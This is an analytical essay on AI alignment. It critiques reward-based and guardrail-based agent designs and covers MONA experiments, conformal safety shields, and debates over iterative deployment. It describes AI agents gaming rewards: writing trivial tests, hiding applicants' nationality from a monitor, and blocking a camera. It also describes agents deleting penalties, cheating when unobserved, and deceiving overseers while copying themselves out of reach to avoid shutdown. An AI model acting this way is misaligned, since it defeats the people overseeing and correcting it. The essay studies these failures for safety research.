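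Byrnes has also described how a safeguard could disappear this way. Suppose the reward function heavily penalizes coercion, but the agent has never coerced anybody. The penalty has never fired, so it hasn't affected what the agent wants. If the agent can edit its reward function, it may delete the penalty before it ever fires.

### Three ways for a proposed reward to fail

People often respond to Byrnes by suggesting their own reward functions. In July 2026 he sorted the most popular suggestions into three types, and Silver and Sutton's proposal has elements of all three.

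| Type of proposal | Why Byrnes rejects it | Where it appears in Silver and Sutton's plan |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity that would be harmful if maximised | An agent rewarded when its supervisor presses "approve" could kidnap the supervisor's children | Step counts, exam results, reported satisfaction |
| An aim too vague to assess, such as "flourishing" | Nobody can check it until somebody writes it as code | "Human well-being", in Silver's podcast remarks |
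| A trained model that does the scoring | A strong search finds odd inputs that the model wrongly scores highly | The neural network that outputs the reward |

An auditor should treat measurable quantities and vague aims differently. For a measurable quantity, it helps to put "ruthlessly maximise" in front of it and see which plans come to mind, as Byrnes recommends. A vague aim is underspecified rather than false.

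The trained scorer is the hardest of the three to judge. If a program searches for the image that a trained classifier rates highest for some object, it usually finds something that looks like static. Similarly, developers tune chatbots with a scorer trained on human ratings, and if the tuning goes too far, the model may just print "bean bean bean". They avoid this by limiting how much the tuning can change the model. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that developers can accept this limit only because a chatbot already has most of its abilities from imitating text. An agent that has to learn nearly everything from reward would stay incompetent under the same limit.

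That is a plausible argument about algorithms that don't exist yet. The evidence so far shows that trained scorers fail when a model is optimized against them, but a model that repeats "bean" is useless rather than dangerous. Byrnes expects a better learning algorithm to turn the same weakness into competent pursuit of a strange goal. Unlike a fixed classifier, Silver and Sutton's scorer also keeps learning from the user, so it could lower its score for a trick after she has seen it.

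### Agents that fall short of maximising, or that understand what people meant

A real agent might not maximise its reward at all. The best-known version of this reply is Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that reward changes an agent's habits during training, and that an agent shaped this way need not care about reward itself. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza might still choose the pizza if it had to give up the reward to get it.

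This reply is an objection to premise 4, that the agent will find and prefer a harmful strategy, and it partly succeeds. The fitness tables assume that the agent always picks the highest number, but a real agent might never think of the paint shaker. It might also keep its early habits. If a weak agent nags its user, she will complain, and it may learn to leave her alone long before it could threaten her. Byrnes answers that a chess program learns early that losing its queen is bad, but a strong program still finds when sacrificing it wins.

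Turner also added a note in 2023 restricting the argument to simpler methods that learn without a model of the world, whereas Silver and Sutton want their agent to plan with one. In any case, Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on the agent being a perfect maximiser. He expects agents to want the things that usually come just before a reward more than the reward itself. An agent with a mixture of such wants is no safer unless concern for people is among them. He thinks "make the supervisor smile" is easier to learn from reward than "be kind to the supervisor", because smiles are closer in time to the reward and match it more exactly. The reply therefore makes disaster less certain but gives no reason to expect good behaviour.

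A capable agent would probably understand what its designers meant by "improve my fitness", but the learning rule above contains a reward and some estimates, and doesn't refer to the designers' intentions. Byrnes asks readers to imagine aliens who announce that they created humanity but made a mistake, and that people were supposed to eat their children. We could understand the aliens perfectly and still refuse to do what they intended.

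An appeal to understanding does not by itself answer premise 2, that the agent's wants come from its reward. The appeal is stronger if the agent starts out as a language model, because a system that learned from human text may have picked up human habits along with its knowledge. Byrnes accepts the apparent niceness of current language models as some evidence in their favour. Silver and Sutton expect experience to eventually dwarf human data, so they would also need a reason to think those habits survive.

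### Short-term goals and MONA

Goals with short horizons weaken premise 1 because they remove the incentive to find long, unforeseen strategies. For example, an agent with an hour to improve somebody's fitness has little use for stolen money or copies of itself. The most developed version of this approach comes from Google DeepMind, where Silver worked when he co-wrote the essay. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval".

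An ordinary agent learns to choose the action that maximises its immediate reward plus all the discounted rewards it expects later. Under MONA, it maximises only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still learn to take a useful first step in a long project, but only if the overseer can see why the step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. A MONA agent can still gain by fooling the overseer about the present step.

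They tested the method in three small settings:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote test cases and then a program to pass them. Under ordinary training it learned to write tests so simple that passing them was trivial. With MONA it got a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Judging loans.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone and described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality made no difference to its decisions.
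- **Pushing blocks.** A simple agent on a grid had to push one block into a hole, after which a camera would end the round. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one of the blocks and score twice. The MONA agent did not.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from DeepMind's released data on a version of the block task. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases. MONA with a perfect overseer led to no cheating, and to the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases.

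A perfect overseer is only possible in a toy problem, so Heath also trained models to do the approving. The best run again had no cheating, but the agent completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases. This is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that can hardly push a block is unlikely to manage a more complicated trick. Heath's runs were also very short, at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might raise the success rate or bring the cheating back.

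In the loan task, the protection failed when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a second, frozen model made the decision. The agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. The researchers concluded that approval must depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, and never on its observed results.

This is very close to what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. They reject such rewards because they stop an agent from going beyond what people understand, and MONA relies on them for the same reason. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and doubt that MONA could have produced Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. Byrnes finds the method too limiting and thinks that real AGI will probably need long-term goals. So the reply can defeat premise 1, at least in small experiments, but Silver and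 Sutton could use it only by giving up much of the reason for their roadmap. MONA also does not prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected test answers.

### Teaching the reward to penalise cheating

Silver and Sutton's best reply is probably that the outer loop can correct bad rewards. When the user finds her tracker on the paint shaker, she complains, and the network learns to give that trick a low score. After enough complaints, the network might learn to penalise cheating in general, which would make premise 3 false.

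Byrnes argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that a reward based only on visible behaviour can punish only the cheating that somebody detects. A penalty for cheating therefore looks the same to the agent as a penalty for getting caught.

In the fitness example, honest coaching earns 7.2, and coercion with a forced report earns 9.5. If coercion earns 0 when discovered, and p is the chance of discovery, then coercion has the higher expected reward when (1 − p) × 9.5 is more than 7.2, which means p is below about 24%. If coercion earns −40 when discovered, that threshold falls to about 5%. Heavier penalties shrink the range of p in which cheating has the higher expected reward, but no finite penalty removes it.

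Byrnes notes that existing programs easily learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue, so an agent would not necessarily learn "don't cheat" before "don't cheat unless nobody will find out". He also doubts that staged temptations would change what the agent wants. A prisoner whom the guards have caught escaping several times learns which escapes fail but still wants to be free, so he will leave if a riot kills the guards and opens the gates.

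The loan experiment shows that a model can learn to slip information past a monitor, but not that the penalty for mentioning nationality taught it to. The model hid nationality when it was penalized for mentioning it, but it also did so when Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded it for mentioning nationality. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before the training began.

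Byrnes's argument also assumes that the agent sometimes gets away with cheating and learns from it. If detection were good enough to prevent this throughout training, the agent's behaviour at its first chance to cheat undetected would depend on how it generalised, which nobody can yet predict with confidence. Paul Christiano has suggested using a reward function that becomes smarter along with the agent. Byrnes concedes that AI assistants might keep an agent of similar ability from going very far wrong, but he expects them to miss some cases and the agent to learn from those.

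The reply therefore weakens premise 3 but doesn't refute it. How much it helps depends on whether the user, or whatever assists her, can detect new forms of cheating faster than the agent can learn to hide them. Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect this. Their mechanism could correct the faults that a user notices and is free to report, but they don't adequately support the claim that it can correct "any misalignment".

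## Built-in drives and guardrails in world-model designs

Silver and Sutton want a reward that changes as the user reacts to it, whereas LeCun proposes a core set of cost functions that stay as the designers wrote them while the rest of the agent learns. In his 2022 paper, these were mostly drives, such as hunger and empathy. He now talks more about guardrails, which limit what an agent may do while it pursues a task.

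### The 2022 architecture

In LeCun's design, a robot making crêpes (an example adapted from Meta AI) uses a perception module to estimate the state of the kitchen from its sensors. An actor module then plans by search, trying out sequences of actions, such as ladling batter and tilting the pan, in the world model until it finds one that the cost module assigns a low total cost. A short-term memory records states and their costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for the task.

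The safety of the design depends mainly on the cost module. For a state s it computes

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

The IC terms are intrinsic costs, which the designers hard-wire and training never changes. The TC terms make up the critic, which is trained on the stored record to predict future intrinsic costs. The weights u and v set how much each term counts.

Each term in the intrinsic cost (IC) is a drive. LeCun's examples include pain when something pushes too hard on the robot, hunger when its power runs low, curiosity about new situations, pleasure in company and praise, and discomfort at human pain, which he compares to empathy. The cost would also rise when the robot is near a fire or holding a dangerous tool. He wants the intrinsic costs to be immutable, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

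The terms are fixed, but the configurator can change their weights so that the agent focuses on different subgoals. If it set the weight on human pain to zero during a hurried breakfast, the robot would still have that drive, but it would have no effect. Meta AI listed how to build and train the configurator among the open questions.

The robot can also act without evaluating the cost. Planning is slow, so LeCun's design trains a separate network to copy the actions that planning produced. That network then chooses actions directly from the perceived state. After making a thousand crêpes, the robot might flip one without predicting where it will land.

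### Safe by design, not by fine-tuning

LeCun (2024), in the Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, separated an agent's task objective from its guardrail objectives. The task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. Guardrail objectives are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", and they apply to every predicted state along the way and at every level of a plan. For a trip from New York to Paris, the agent would apply them first to the rough plan of getting to the airport and catching a plane, and then to the details of going down to the street and hailing a taxi.

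The strongest form of the claim is that such a system is safe because of how it chooses actions. A language model learns good behaviour from examples during fine-tuning, so it may behave badly when a prompt is unlike them. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun points out that training always misses a long tail of questions. An objective-driven system predicts what each candidate plan would do, rejects the plans that break a guardrail, and chooses among the rest, so it does not need an example of good behaviour for each situation. A clever prompt could change its task but not its guardrails. If its predictions and guardrails are both right, it will act safely even in situations that nobody trained it for.

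This is an advantage over a learned habit. LeCun's broader argument against language models is weaker. In his slides, he assumes that each token (a word or part of one) has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and under 1% for 5,000. But the formula is based on the assumptions that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from one. LeCun acknowledged in Seoul in October 2026 that AI can already prove mathematical theorems, as the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026). A proof fails if it contains one uncorrected error. Even if language models do have the failings LeCun describes, that isn't evidence that guardrails work.

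AMI Labs has made the claim part of its business. Its launch page lists industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare among the uses where controllability and safety matter most. LeCun repeated the reasoning in April, when he told an audience that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

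In October LeCun dismissed worries about rogue AI agents, including the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him calling such incidents "totally preventable" and blaming leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He may be right about the cause, but a sandbox, like a guardrail, is a limit that its designers expect to hold, so the incident is a reason to ask how anyone would know that a guardrail is well designed.

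### What the guarantee covers

Planning under guardrails can be written as follows:

- **Choose** the actions a₀, a₁, …, a_{N−1} that minimise Task(ŝ_N)
- **subject to** G(ŝ_t) = 0 for every step t from 1 to N.

Here ŝ_t is the state that the world model predicts after t actions. Task measures how far the final state is from the goal. G is the guardrail, which gives 0 for an acceptable state and a positive number for an unacceptable one.

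LeCun's slides describe guardrails as costs that the planner minimises along with the task cost. Read literally, this means minimising Task(ŝ_N) + w[G(ŝ₁) + … + G(ŝ_N)], where w is a weight. This gives weaker protection than the strict version. Suppose a child is standing between the stove and the table. The robot can wait for her to move and serve the crêpe in 9 minutes, or carry the hot pan over her head and serve it in 4. The guardrail gives the faster plan a total penalty of 1. If the task cost is the time in minutes and w is 3, the faster plan costs 7 and the slower one 9, so the planner chooses the faster one. It chooses the slower plan only when w is above 5. Under the strict version, the robot can't choose the faster plan whatever the weight. AMI Labs' phrase "subject to safety guardrails" suggests the strict version, so that is the one to test.

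Even the strict version guarantees only that G is zero for the predicted states. Several other conditions must hold before we can conclude that nobody will get hurt.

| What also has to be true | How it could fail in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| The estimate of the present state includes everything that matters | The camera does not show how hot the pan is |
| The real states match the predicted ones | The model predicts that the child will stay at the table, but she runs to the stove |
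| A zero from the guardrail means that the state is harmless | The guardrail penalises contact between the pan and a person, but hot butter drips on her |
| Any harm would appear within N steps | The plan ends with the crêpe on the plate and the gas still on |
| Every action goes through the planner | The robot flips the crêpe by reflex |

LeCun's design partly addresses some of these problems. The agent can plan for the worst case, so its plan must satisfy the guardrail whether the child stays or runs, provided the world model treats both as plausible. The critic can estimate costs beyond the plan's last step, although it may be wrong about unfamiliar plans. Designers could also apply the guardrail check to reflexes, but this would slow the reflexes down.

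Curiosity makes the prediction problem worse. LeCun told Manyika that when a system is uncertain what an action will do, it should try it and observe the result. This is a sensible way to learn, but it sends the agent to the situations where its predictions, and therefore its guardrail checks, are least reliable. A designer would have to prevent experiments that could end badly, and the agent would need to identify them using the same unreliable predictions.

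### Ten harmful plans in a million

A guardrail that is nearly always right can still fail, because a planner checks many plans. Suppose G wrongly gives a zero to 1 in 100,000 harmful plans, and the planner considers a million harmful plans. About ten will get through. If the errors are independent, the chance that none gets through is about 1 in 22,000.

Whether the robot picks one of the ten harmful plans depends on how well they do at the task. If harmful plans are no faster than harmless ones, the robot picks one about once in 100,000 searches. At one search per second, that is about once every 28 hours, although the robot would carry out only the first action before searching again, and might then choose a different plan. If harmful plans are always faster, the robot picks one nearly every time. Real tasks fall somewhere in between, but designers often need a guardrail precisely because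 the forbidden plan is a shortcut, such as carrying the pan over the child.

The error rate may also be misleading, because engineers would probably measure it on a sample of ordinary plans. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, which would let the planner calculate which small changes to a plan would lower the guardrail's penalty. The planner could then start with a rejected plan and adjust it until the penalty disappears, either because the plan has become safe or because the guardrail wrongly accepts it. Wrong acceptances could be far more common among these adjusted plans than 1 in 100,000, and a test on ordinary plans would not reveal this.

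### Byrnes on hunger, curiosity and empathy

Two years before criticizing Silver and Sutton's reward, Byrnes made a similar case against LeCun in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). Byrnes argues that some of the proposed drives would work against human control. An agent that wants to avoid hunger has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it. It might sweet-talk them, or arrange to recharge itself without asking. Pain and curiosity raise the same problem, since people might hurt the agent or fail to give it anything interesting to do.

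Byrnes argues that leaving those drives out may not solve the problem, because an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and instrumental convergence would remain a problem with almost any ambitious goal, such as designing a better solar cell. He also doesn't think that treating the agent well would be enough, since people with no conscience feel hunger and pain too, and being treated kindly doesn't make them kind.

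This part of the critique applies most directly to the 2022 version, because a later design with one task and some guardrails needs no hunger drive. The solar-cell example still applies to the later design, so its guardrails would have to rule out plans that resist human control. Someone would then have to define resistance in terms of predicted states.

LeCun's answer to selfish drives in 2022 was to add social ones. Byrnes argues that nobody knows what code to write for them. The paper gives them only a few phrases, so he guesses at an implementation:

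1. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are feeling joy, whether it is in human company, whether somebody is praising it, and whether somebody is in pain.
2. A weighted average combines the ratings, with a negative weight on pain.
3. A neural network learns to predict this average from any video frame.
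4. The designers freeze the network and install it among the intrinsic costs.

Suppose the robot straps people into beds and gives them morphine and heroin until they are delirious and thank it for keeping the drip running. The network might well give this top scores for interaction, joy, company and praise, and detect no pain. Byrnes guesses that some failure of this kind is pretty likely and sees no strong reason to expect otherwise, though he does not say that the robot would necessarily want this particular outcome.

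He identifies two problems with out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in training. The first is that the frozen network, which learned from ordinary scenes, may misjudge strange ones. In his example, a robot that likes watching films of happy people starts editing its own and discovers that certain odd textures make a film extremely pleasing because they fool the network. The second, which also applies to Silver and Sutton's agent, is that the critic may misjudge a plan unlike anything the robot has done. Fixing one problem would not fix the other. Even if the network scored empathy perfectly, the critic could wrongly predict a high score for a harmful plan. If the critic were perfect, the robot would still pursue whatever the faulty network rewards. The planner's search makes both problems worse.

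If nobody can modify the intrinsic costs, the agent can't tamper with them, but the designers can't fix their flaws either. For example, if the designers find that odd textures fool the network, they can't correct it without giving up that rule. They could replace the network in the next version of the robot, but Byrnes doubts that such patches would help much, because making neural networks reliable on deliberately misleading inputs is an unsolved problem.

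Byrnes admits that his heroin example refutes only his own guess at the design. His more general point is harder to answer. The paper names the drives the agent should have and where they would go, but gives no method for computing them and no reason to think they would outweigh the others. By the definition used here, the claim that the agent will be empathetic is hand-waved, even if it is reasonable for a vision paper to leave much else open. The guardrail claim is better supported, because LeCun describes a mechanism that others can build and test.

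### Reading the world model instead of the camera

One reader objected that Byrnes had misread the design, and that the intrinsic cost would take as input the latent variables of the world model and the perception module, not raw video. Latent variables are the internal numbers these modules use to represent the situation. LeCun's paper supports this reading, since it describes the cost module's input as the current or predicted state of the world. A film of a happy person and an actual happy person may look alike on camera, but a good world model should represent them differently.

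Byrnes accepts that this might reduce the first problem, but he doesn't see why it would eliminate it, and it doesn't change the critic's errors. He also thinks it creates new difficulties. A list of numbers that encodes how the robot interprets a scene is harder for people to label than a video frame. If somebody feels physically good but is distressed, the right label depends on which aspect the numbers describe. The meaning of the numbers also changes as the world model learns, while the cost function that reads them has to stay fixed.

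Experiments with robots have since found a more basic problem. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes two ways the representation can cause a guardrail to fail. In an estimation gap, the representation leaves out a fact that is hard to observe, such as the temperature of an object seen through an ordinary camera. In a prediction gap, the model can detect a failure once it happens but can't predict it. For example, it can detect a spill but can't predict one without information about whether the bottle is full.

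A guardrail can't react to what the model's representation leaves out. AMI Labs designs its world models to leave out details that nobody can predict, which makes sense for the exact motion of leaves on a tree. But some dangerous details are also hard to predict, so the designers need a way to make sure that the model keeps them. A temperature sensor could detect that a pan is hot, but it is less clear what sensor would detect that somebody is only pretending to be happy.

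### Leventov's altruism controller

Roman Leventov's *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes repairing the design with an "altruism controller", a module that tracks how much the social and selfish drives normally contribute to decisions in each context. Saving power might reasonably dominate when the robot decides how to move its arm, but concern for people should dominate when it plans its day. If a plan for the day depended unusually heavily on the selfish drives, the controller would make the agent think again at a higher level or reconfigure the actor. Leventov would also add parts to the critic that check whether a plan shows sound reasoning in fields such as ethics, physics and psychology.

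The controller could catch a case in which selfish drives openly outweigh social ones, but it would do little in the heroin example, where the social drives favour the harmful plan. Leventov says that the controller could fail, that an agent able to tamper with itself could tamper with any module, and that his approach needs an enormous amount of new science. Byrnes replied that he had no idea, even vaguely, what code would correspond to the description.

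In the comments on Byrnes's post, Leventov also suggested dealing with the changing latent variables by letting the high-level parts of the world model learn very slowly, or only between versions, so that the cost function and human understanding can keep up. He thought people might need at least five years to adjust to each new kind of mind. This would address the problem, but few companies would accept such a slow schedule, and the agent would lose much of its ability to learn from experience.

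### Parking a truck inside a guardrail

Guardrails on learned world models now work in some robot experiments. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) used the kind of world model LeCun favours to park a simulated car and a tractor-trailer from camera images. They froze the world model and trained additional networks to translate its predictions into physical positions and to mark unsafe areas in the image. The vehicle had to avoid obstacles, stay inside the workspace and, if it had a trailer, avoid jackknifing.

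To allow for prediction errors, they used a method called conformal prediction. In an invented example, the researchers take 99 recorded drives that the networks did not learn from and find the largest prediction error in each. To cover 90% of cases, they take the 90th smallest of these errors. If it is 20 centimetres, they treat the vehicle as if it could be up to 20 centimetres from its predicted position at any point. If the next drive comes from the same process as the recorded ones, there is at least a 90% chance that the vehicle will stay within that margin throughout.

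The planner then checks the whole margin against the guardrails. It keeps the part of a plan from which the vehicle could still stop safely, and checks the final plan again because averaging several safe plans can produce an unsafe one. With this shield, the tractor-trailer's parking success rate rose from 60.4% to 82.3%, and its rate of constraint violations fell from 34.4% to zero. There were no violations in the full set of 288 shielded trials across three tasks. That is a good result, although it is still compatible with a true violation rate of about 1 in 100.

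The formal guarantee is narrower, since it assumes that the obstacles stay still and that the vehicle can stop safely at the start, and it applies at the end of each block of actions. Kim and colleagues also state that it does not hold for all the candidate plans at once. It extends to the chosen plan only if that plan resembles the recorded drives in the statistical sense that the method requires. There is some reason to doubt that it will, because the planner picks the plan that looks best, and a plan may look best because of a prediction error. This is the same problem as with the ten harmful plans, although this system's designers took unusual care to avoid it.

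Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, went further and made the guardrail itself a learned network. They trained it on images labelled as violating a constraint or not, then set its threshold so that only a chosen share of known violations would pass. This controls the error rate directly, but certifying a rate of 1 in 100,000 by conformal prediction requires at least 99,999 separate examples of violations. A simulator can produce that many for a robot arm that must stay below a certain height, but nobody could collect them for a catastrophe that has never happened.

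Nath and colleagues also require the predicted states to stay within a region similar to their data, which addresses Byrnes's worry about unfamiliar plans. Byrnes had seen some promise in making an agent want to stay "in the box", but he objected that the obvious ways of doing so would cripple its ability to learn new things and do research. That restriction matters less for a robot arm with a fixed job than for an artificial scientist.

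Other systems do less well. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that between a fifth and a quarter of test episodes ended in a violation, and it states plainly that its method enforces safety in the learned model and not in the environment. Most of the violations followed a plan that the model had already flagged as unsafe, but the system had no fallback. A parking car can brake, while a robot halfway through an operation may have no safe way to stop.

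### Narrow machines and general ones

LeCun's defenders can fairly say that a narrow machine needs only narrow guardrails. A controller for a chemical plant doesn't need empathy. Its engineers can specify limits on temperature and pressure, install sensors to measure both, and calibrate the controller's predictions on the plant's own records. Where limits vary by job, engineers can set them at run time, as in *AnySafe* (2025), a safety filter for robots that takes its constraint from images of what the user wants to avoid. Such a filter is no longer immutable, but that may be an advantage for many machines. This reply answers a large part of Byrnes's critique for most of the uses that AMI Labs lists.

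The experiments with parking and robot arms don't cover the whole roadmap. LeCun told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. His view that all intelligence is specialised doesn't narrow that aim, since a machine specialised in his sense could still do anything a person can. The guardrails on such a machine would have to recognise deception, or a dangerous molecule presented as a useful one, in a world model's predicted states, and none of the experiments attempts this.

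For machines that surpass people, LeCun relies on an analogy. He expects AI systems to work like a staff of research assistants with people as their boss, much as a professor directs PhD students who may be cleverer than she is. The analogy gives his expectation some support, but PhD students have ordinary human sympathies and a conscience, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write those drives.

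## Whether today's evidence carries over, and whether faults can be fixed as they appear

LeCun doesn't expect anybody to get the guardrails right at the first attempt. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years at Meta, he compared AI with jet aircraft. He thinks nobody will switch on a superintelligence untested, just as nobody in 1960 would have sent a thousand people across the ocean in the first transatlantic jet without testing it. Airliners became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering", and he expects AI to become safe the same way.

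The comparison with aviation is reasonable. Engineers never had a theory that listed every way an engine could fail, but they still reduced fatal accidents to about one in 16 million flights (*Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, 2025). TIME's editors noted that thousands of passengers died along the way. LeCun accepts that early mistakes with AI may hurt people too, but he doesn't think one could wipe out humanity.

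OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, makes the same argument. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated its early systems with outsized caution, and initially withheld the language model GPT-2. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, where developers can make each system safe by learning from the one before. Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases models to learn how people use and misuse them and to give society time to adapt. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the document tilted OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

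Both arguments claim that today's systems behave well enough to learn from, and that people will notice and correct whatever goes wrong in the future. OpenAI is careful about the first claim and calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects to the second because humanity might not survive the mistakes OpenAI plans to learn from. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, a company should wait until it knows how to avoid that instead of working it out on the way.

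### What has to be true for iteration to work

An engineer can rely on fixing faults as they appear if four conditions hold. Jet engines meet all of them.

1. **The fault shows.** When a turbine blade breaks on a test stand, everybody in the building hears it.
2. **It shows in time.** A crash kills the people on one aircraft, and the airline can ground the others.
3. **The system does not resist correction.** An engine has no preference about staying in service.
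4. **The fix removes the cause and not just the sign.** Investigators can examine the broken blade and replace the alloy. Disconnecting the warning light would only stop the complaints.

AI developers also sometimes meet these conditions. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused its use inside the company, turned the failures into tests, and rebuilt the safeguards. Staff noticed the faults and nothing prevented the pause, so the first three conditions held. Improving on the tests also led to safer behaviour when the model went back into use, which is some evidence that the fourth held.

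One success of this kind doesn't establish that the conditions will hold for more capable systems. A roadmap that relies on iteration needs a reason to expect each condition to keep holding.

### The usual agent debugging loop

Byrnes thinks the third condition will fail, and that this will cause the first to fail too. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he describes how reinforcement learning researchers get good results even though nobody has solved specification gaming or goal misgeneralisation. They train the agent and see what it does. If it does something they did not intend, they turn it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again, a process he calls "the usual agent debugging loop".

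Byrnes gives the example of an agent that played the boat-racing game Coast Runners and found that it could collect more points by spinning in circles than by finishing the race. The programmers could reward it for passing waypoints along the course, or delete the objects it was circling to collect. Byrnes considers fixing faults this way a great approach for today and expects it to remain one for a while.

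The argument that it must eventually fail goes like this:

1. People train an agent to make plans that survive foreseeable problems. Somebody who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch.
2. At some point the agent wants something that its programmers do not want.
3. It knows that they will switch it off or edit it if they find out, which would prevent it from getting what it wants.
4. To a good planner, this is one more foreseeable problem. The agent behaves well while they are watching, and meanwhile gathers resources or copies itself to somewhere they can't reach.

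The skill that makes the agent useful also lets it avoid correction, so no malice is involved. If Byrnes is right, a company could use the loop to produce better and better demonstrations and growing profits until the agents passed some level of ability and the loop stopped working.

The second step rests on Byrnes's case against particular reward functions. The third requires an agent that knows about its programmers and cares about the future beyond its present task. The argument therefore applies to the agents Silver and Sutton want, which would plan and have long-term goals, but not to a parking controller or an agent trained with MONA. Byrnes's view that the change will come "rather sharply" is the least supported part. He doesn't estimate where the threshold lies, and an agent might spend a long time trying to hide things and doing it badly.

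### Problems that vanish from the dashboard

The fault can also stay hidden without any scheming. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) gives the example of a software executive who is worried about errors and pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop their programs from reporting errors, so the software fails silently and the customers are no better off. This can happen without anyone intending it, because habits that reduce error messages will spread if they are rewarded.

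Wentworth thinks that tuning a chatbot on human ratings has the same effect. Raters penalise the faults they can see, which removes some of those faults and leaves the ones that people systematically overlook. This can happen even with quite weak systems.

Other faults stay hidden because nobody knows what to look for, or because they take too long to appear. In another of his examples, somebody asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage, builds it, finds that it works as promised, and publishes the plans. He never asks whether it is easy to turn into a bomb, and testing whether it generates power would not have prompted him to ask. Leaded petrol is a historical example of a fault that took too long to appear. Engines ran more smoothly with it, and no laboratory trial would have revealed the damage, which showed only after whole populations had used it for decades.

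Wentworth himself raises the obvious objection that organisations hide problems from themselves all the time and humanity is still here. He answers that it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century abilities. That's true, but it makes his argument depend on how much damage a hidden fault could do, more than on whether faults stay hidden.

Wentworth reasons that people will probably survive if iteration works, so researchers who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases in which it doesn't. This is advice about where to spend effort and includes no estimate of how likely iteration is to fail, so a roadmap author could accept all of it and still think failure unlikely. Iteration can also work in part, since researchers can often find a testable version of a hidden problem, as Christiano and colleagues did with the imaginary diamond in the vault.

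Few people have tried to describe how careful iteration might succeed with a very capable system. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, an October 2025 reply to Wentworth, examines whether developers could take an AI that mostly accepts correction in situations like its training and improve it step by step until it always accepts correction. Its author still thinks that trying to build a superintelligence that accepts correction would be reckless and would probably fail.

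### Will weaker systems fail first?

The best reply to Byrnes is that an agent has to be bad at deception before it is good at it. Early agents will try to mislead their programmers and get caught, so the programmers will know that agents may try to deceive them. This is how LeCun's comparison with jets would apply in practice, with a small jet failing before anybody builds the large one.

Byrnes grants that there may be such warnings, but he expects developers to treat them as they treated the burning boat, by changing the training until the behaviour stops, after which "everyone would congratulate themselves for solving the problem". If the agent has only learned which lies people detect, the fix has removed the warning without addressing the cause. He has since added that examples of bad behaviour have always been plentiful. One student's program won at noughts and crosses on an unlimited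 board by choosing squares so far away that its opponent crashed. Despite having had decades to study agents like that, researchers still don't know how to write a reward function that produces a kind one.

That shows that people can see a problem without solving it. But a program that crashes its opponent can't teach us much about deception, because it doesn't know that people exist. We could learn much more from an agent that tried to deceive its programmers and failed. So the reply has some merit, provided that developers stop to look for the cause when they catch an agent lying. One commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that AI companies would do this, given how they have responded to failures so far.

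Another commenter argued that companies will have to learn to stop agents from gaming their rewards before they can build extremely capable ones. An agent that games its rewards isn't very capable, because it writes papers that look good but don't work, or code that passes its tests but fails in use. In the commenter's view, what companies learn from preventing this should also help with alignment.

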